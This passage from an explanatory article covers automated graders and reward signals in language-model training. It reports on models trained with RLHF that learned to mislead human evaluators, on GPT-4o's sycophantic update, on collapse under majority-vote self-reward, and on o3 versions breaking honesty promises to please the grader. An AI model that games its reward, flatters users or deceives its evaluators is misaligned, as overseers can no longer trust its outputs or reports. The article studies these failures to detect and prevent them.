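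Dorner and colleagues also show that a fairly accurate grader can reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader's own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the key, and 80 of them are right. One model gets the same 80 right and 10 more, and a better model gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The first model matches the key on 90 questions, because it shares 10 of the grader's mistakes. The better model shares only five, so it matches on 85. Without further assumptions, the grader would need to agree with human verdicts on 99% of each model's answers for a developer to be sure of correctly ranking two models that are two points apart.

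### Where the next human label helps most

A developer still needs human labels, and it makes sense to collect them for items where the grader has little information about what experts would say. The grader's uncertainty about the verdict doesn't reliably identify these items. A grader may predict that 60% of experts will pass a reply because it lacks that information or because experts really are split 60–40, and more labels help only in the first case.

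Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates disagreement among people from uncertainty about how much they disagree. The grader predicts how a pool of people would split on a reply, and a statistical model uses the labels already collected to estimate how many human labels that prediction should count as. If it counts as five, a 60–40 prediction is treated as three passes and two fails, and real labels are added to these. For a reply with no human labels, the estimated share of people who would pass it is 60%, give or take 20 percentage points. For a reply with 45 labels split 27 to 18, the estimate is still 60%, but give or take only 7 points. The next label should go to the first reply, even though the two look equally uncertain from the 60–40 split alone.

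Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, hiding most of the hundred human labels per item. With a budget for relabelling a tenth of the items, the method removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing the items with the most total uncertainty. However, simply choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3. The grader was about equally familiar with all the items, so estimating how far to trust each prediction could add little. Lail acknowledges that the decisive test needs items that vary in how familiar they are to the grader. Until that test is done, a developer could reasonably relabel the items with the fewest labels.

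The grader's stated confidence was no substitute for checking its verdicts against human ones. Lail had the same grader predict the rolls of weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information, but 15 when the description revealed nearly everything and its predictions were almost perfect.

With human labels, Lail's method learns only what people would say, so it can't find a mistake that they all make.

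### When the grader contradicts the experts

A grader that disagrees with a human consensus may be right, just as a model may be right when it contradicts an answer key. If a panel is right 95% of the time and a grader 90%, and their errors are independent, the grader is right in about a third of their disagreements. The usual procedure counts every disagreement as the grader's error.

The best way to settle disputed items is to have people judge them again without seeing either verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a check of this kind on 990 items from three tests. People judged every item where at least one of two graders disagreed with the stored label, and a control sample where both agreed with it, which can reveal mistakes shared by the graders and the labels. A language model rated the same items, and another person decided only those where the model and the first person differed.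 This saves time but misses any mistake that the first person and the model both made.

Asking a stronger model to settle disagreements is quicker but provides weaker evidence. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of graders and a human disagreed about whether 121 of 1,000 proofs should pass. GPT-5.5 graded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier verdicts and agreed with the panel on 18. The study rightly treats this only as a sign that many of the disagreements didn't come from obvious mistakes by the panel, since GPT-5.5 might share the panel's errors.

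Some of these disputes have a simpler explanation. The human could give any grade from 0 to 7, but the graders could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that the panel passed and the human failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. A grader that judged such a proof mostly right but incomplete had to choose between 1 and 6, and 6 was a pass. Mismatches like this are worth checking for before paying anyone to judge the items again.

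The right response to a confirmed disagreement depends on the question. If a pharmacist checks a reference work and finds that the grader was right about a drug interaction, the developer should correct the label and recalculate the error rates of both the grader and the original reviewers. If the question is whether a message sounds rude, no reference work can overrule the reviewers, but a larger sample of people can. This happened with the ChaosNLI example about a woman wearing headphones, where a grader that contradicted the original majority would have been right about what people in general think.

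### What to report about a grader

Chehbouni and colleagues propose that anyone who uses an automated grader should publish answers to 45 questions, arranged on five cards. This table gives some of the questions, with invented answers for a grader that checks a chatbot's replies about medicines:

| Card | Some of its questions | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Who is the evaluation for, and what are the known risks? | A company deciding whether to release the chatbot; a patient could follow unsafe advice |
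| Evaluation criteria | What are you evaluating, and what do the criteria miss? | Whether a reply is safe to follow; they miss whether patients would understand it |
| Prototyping | Which models and prompts did you test, and did you include hard cases? | Three models with four prompts each, on 300 random replies and 100 that had divided pharmacists |
| Pipeline | Which version did you use, when, and how do you compute the score? | The exact version, date and prompt; a reply fails if it breaks any safety criterion |
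| Evaluation | How did you check the grader, and what harm could a wrong score do? | Separate error rates for safe and unsafe replies; a wrong pass could lead to kidney damage |

Some of the questions come before any measurement, such as whether the developer should evaluate the concept at all and whose values the criteria reflect. Chehbouni and colleagues stress that agreement with a human reference is only one aspect of a score's validity. For example, a grader could match pharmacists perfectly on criteria that leave out something patients need. The cards draw on existing measurement research, and the paper doesn't test whether filling them in leads to better graders. Even so, a reader who knows the prompt, the version and the hard cases can repeat the check, which is impossible if the developer reports only "85% agreement with experts".

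Chehbouni and colleagues also criticise the habit of treating a grader as valid because an earlier study found that it worked. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), which compares ways of answering questions about meetings, cites a 2023 study to support using a model as a grader. In that study, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This result is weak evidence about how well a different grader would judge answers about meetings. The 2026 paper makes better use of an earlier finding that GPT-4's scores on a ten-point scale distinguished only about three levels of quality, and so uses a three-point scale for its own grader.

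The most useful numbers to publish are the four counts behind the error rates: good outputs accepted, good outputs rejected, bad outputs accepted and bad outputs rejected. The developer should report them separately for each model, because a grader can be lenient towards one model and strict with another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a way to build such error rates into the final estimate, and notes that most developers still either treat the grader's verdicts as ground truth or apply rough corrections. In addition, He and colleagues ask for each person's individual ratings, so that others can calculate a matched baseline. The developer should measure all of these figures again when the grader's provider updates it, or when the grader starts to score a model that is much better than those in the original sample.

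## Training a model on a consensus standard

A developer can use judges' verdicts to train a model as well as to score it. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is the judges' approval, a standard that was good enough for measuring can fail in training, because the model learns to produce whatever the judges approve, including wrong answers they approve by mistake.

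Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions, and the judges accept every right answer and one in ten wrong ones. They accept 60 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so the model scores 64%, and 6.25% of the accepted answers are wrong. The developer then trains the model on the judges' approval. The model learns to give convincing wrong answers to the other 40 questions, but not to solve any of them. The judges now accept all 100 answers, so the score rises to 100%, but 40% of the accepted answers are wrong.

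The judges' error rate of one in ten applied to the wrong answers that the original model wrote. Training has changed which wrong answers they see, so their error rate can change even though they are no more careless than before.

A model can easily produce a wrong answer that judges accept. If it writes 32 answers to a question it can't solve, and each has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that the judges accept at least one is about 97%. The effect on training depends on why they accepted it. If they made a random mistake, no kind of wrong answer is rewarded more than another, and right answers still receive far more reward. But if they trust any answer that quotes a statistic, the model can learn to quote statistics. Judges who accept 10% of wrong answers at random can therefore provide a safer reward than judges who accept only 2%, if the model can trigger the latter's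 mistakes at will.

### Models that became better at convincing people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with real evaluators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model usually learns to predict people's ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the story, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. The researchers tried two reward models for this task. One was a general model trained on which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and the other was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such stories. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their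 own tests on it. Students in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by basing the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
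| Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the change. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness can't explain it either. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

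In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the software cut each story so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have determined the right answer. The reward model never received the story. When they gave both models the full story and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they trained the newer model with the text still missing, accuracy stayed close to guessing, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only the reading task with the general reward, and used no human evaluators.

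Wen's team replied, in the version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because busy people can't check a long article either. Many judges are in that position, but a model that can't find the right answer, and whose judge can't recognise it, can earn more reward only by being more persuasive. The reading experiment doesn't show how often this happens when both the model and the judge have the text.

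The programming result is less vulnerable because about two-thirds of the problem descriptions fitted within the limit. A cap on program length may still have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

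OpenAI's update included several changes, among them a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user ratings had probably added to the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. The account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

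The update generally scored well on OpenAI's internal tests, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because users had responded well. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal as the new reward, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups would do well in it whether or not its advice was any better.

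OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update and concluded that launching it had been "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It treated users' approval as evidence that a reply was good. If it had defined a good reply as one that users like, it would have had no reason to withdraw the update.

Sycophancy can also come from training data that doesn't openly reward it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They found no pair in which the preferred reply gave in to a mistaken user.

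In about half of the pairs, a large model had written the preferred reply and a small one the rejected reply. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies produced 0.6%. The rule "prefer the stronger model's reply" had rewarded everything that distinguished the two models, including a habit that hardly showed in any single reply. A developer who checked the labels one by one would probably have approved them. (A more direct route, which Shapira and colleagues describe in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), is that people prefer replies that share their views, and the reward model learns that agreement is good.)

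### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Human approval is expensive, so some researchers use the model's own majority answer as the standard. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without the correct answers. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and the most common one becomes the label. An answer scores 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

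Training on consensus answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of problems. The MATH-500 result was close to that of training on the true answers. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

A simplified calculation shows how such a reward can raise accuracy while making some answers worse. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer and shrinks the others in proportion. On some questions the right answer starts at 50% and a popular wrong one at 40%, and on others it is the other way round:

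| Chance of giving the right answer | If the right answer leads | If the wrong answer leads |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% |
| After one round | 67% | 27% |
| After five rounds | 97% | 2% |

If the right answer starts as the model's most likely answer on 60% of the questions, overall accuracy rises from 46% to 59%. On the remaining questions, the model used to give the right answer two times in five and now almost never does. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that, with this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 as training continues, whether or not that answer is right.

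Real training can produce better results than this calculation suggests, because training on one question also affects the model's answers to others. In one of Zuo and colleagues' tests, the trained model's average accuracy was over 20 points higher than the accuracy of the original model's majority vote.

They also point out that a wrong label can produce mostly right rewards. Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten attempts give 15 three times, 12 once and six other numbers once each. The label is 15, which is wrong, but the six other wrong answers correctly earn nothing. On the AIME problems, only 37% of the labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were. That 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because rewards can be mostly right and still go only to wrong answers. In the example, six of the ten rewards are right, but only the three attempts that gave 15 earn anything.

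### What later studies of majority rewards found

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on three sets of training problems. On two of them, the model's best accuracy on new problems matched that of a model trained on the true answers. On the third and largest set, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the other sets when training ran longer.

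*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes such a collapse in a model trained on science questions. When asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel. Since all its attempts ended in 0, they agreed and earned the full reward. The vote then provided no evidence about the question, because the model no longer based its answers on its calculations.

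*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that performance rose and then fell with every method it tested that based the reward on the model's own answers or confidence. The timing of the fall depended mainly on how well the original model's confidence matched its accuracy. Training on very few questions avoided the collapse, even when every initial majority answer was wrong, so the safest use of this reward is brief training on a small set of questions.

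Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem through training and found that models got worse at 21.6% of problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7%. Llama-3.2-3B got worse at 53.8% of MATH-500 problems even as its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Models rarely recovered once a wrong answer had become dominant.

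Lin and colleagues go too far in calling the headline gains largely an illusion. They count a problem as "learned" only if the model could hardly ever solve it before. Qwen3-4B improved from 52.9% to 89.1% on MATH-500, yet only 0.4% of the problems counted as learned. Someone who asks a question only once still benefits when the model goes from sometimes answering it correctly to nearly always doing so.

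Increasing the number of votes doesn't remove the danger, just as a larger panel of labellers doesn't correct a common misconception. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra votes remove only the errors that come from an unrepresentative sample of answers. If the answer the model gives most often is wrong, the developer usually can't discover this without outside evidence. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, but this filters out only close votes, not wrong answers that the model gives consistently. Training a second model to check the answers doesn't help much either if its training labels come from the same votes, as *TRUER* (2026) points out.

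### Models that side with the grader

In all these cases, a model learned particular answers or habits that graders approved of. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader wants and providing it. Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, to change what the copies believed. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. The researchers then put both copies in a situation where the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

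They tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version was honest 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though, according to the documents, the leadership preferred a finished task. On questions of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers. When the documents set users against developers instead, the results changed comparatively little during training.

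This is good evidence that the tendency increased in this run, but it comes from coding tasks and from versions of o3 that OpenAI didn't release. The invented documents might also have favoured one side in some way the researchers missed. To check the method, they trained three other models to please the grader, users or the leadership, and on short programming tasks it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

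Mistakes in the standard are a bigger problem for a developer when the model can infer what its judges want, because such a model can adapt to new labellers. A model that has learned only one trick for getting high ratings may fail when the labellers change.

### Countermeasures

The simplest safeguard is to have experts secretly check some of the answers that the judges accept. In the 100-question example, if experts checked 50 randomly chosen accepted answers, they would find about three wrong ones before training and about 20 after. A rise from 6% to 10% would be much harder to detect, because the number of wrong answers they found would rise only from about three to five.

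The experts' verdicts must not be part of the reward, or the model will start learning which errors the experts miss. Repeatedly using the verdicts to choose between versions of the model has a similar but weaker effect, so the checks need fresh questions from time to time. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. This preserves the best version of the model but doesn't fix the reward.

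Using better-informed judges addresses the cause more directly. Chandna and colleagues' repeat of the reading task suggests how much this can matter, although they also changed the model. Asking a second model to criticise or debate the answers may also help when it gives judges information they lack.

Developers can also replace the judges or revise the rubric during training. If new judges reject half of the 40 convincing wrong answers in the example, the score drops from 100% to 80% and the model loses part of its reward for persuasion. Further training will then reward wrong answers that the new judges accept, so one replacement isn't enough. New judges also won't help with a misconception they share with the old ones.

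*Co-rewarding* (2025) indirectly supports varying the source of the verdicts. The method rewords each question and uses the majority answer to one version as the label for the other. Training stayed stable where training with an ordinary majority reward collapsed, and just adding the reworded questions to the training set didn't have the same effect. But one model still answered both versions, so this check would miss any mistake the model makes on both. Højmark and colleagues also worry that correcting a model may teach it only what the grader now rewards.

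The safest reward comes from a check that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities became much more common on harder problems, and proposed giving more weight to votes that a software tool has verified. He, Zuo and colleagues report early evidence that, where checking an answer is easier than solving the problem, rewards based on checking keep improving a model without the usual collapse. These checks still have to be sound, because a model trained on the faulty tests in SWE-Bench Pro would learn to satisfy the faults.

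Rewarding only what a program can check would exclude much of what developers want to improve. A program can compare the dose in a chatbot's reply with a reference work, but it can't determine whether the reply explains the risks clearly to a worried patient. A developer can reward correct doses automatically and use human approval sparingly to reward clear explanations, with more frequent expert checks.

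### Signs that training has gone wrong

| Sign | Where it appeared | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rises while audited accuracy stays flat | Wen's reading and programming tasks | Whether judges now accept more wrong answers |
| The reward jumps suddenly | Shafayat's collapsed model | Recent answers, read in full |
| Different questions get the same answer | The model that always answered 0 | Whether the final answer follows from the reasoning |
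| Majority answers change often, then settle | Lin's degraded problems | A sample of the settled answers, against a trusted key |
| Experts are uneasy although users are pleased | The GPT-4o update | The specific behaviour that bothers them |

A model's approval score can rise for a good reason even when its accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and judges accept 54 of its right answers and 10 of its 40 wrong ones, for a score of 64%. After training, it still gets 60 right, but its score is 70%. If the judges now accept all 60 right answers and the same 10 wrong ones, the model has learned to explain itself better. If they accept 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, it has learned to mislead them. Telling these cases apart requires counting the accepted right answers and the accepted wrong answers separately.

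The fourth sign is useful because it needs no answer key. Lin and colleagues measured how often a problem's majority answer changed from one training step to the next. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, 41.1% of the sampled answers were right while the majority was still changing often, and 3.3% once it had settled. The majority also settles when the model converges on the right answer, so a developer who sees it settle still has to check whether the answer is right. A training method that responded to this sign reduced the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% for that model. Average accuracy across four tests rose from 24.1% with the ordinary majority reward to 29.2%.
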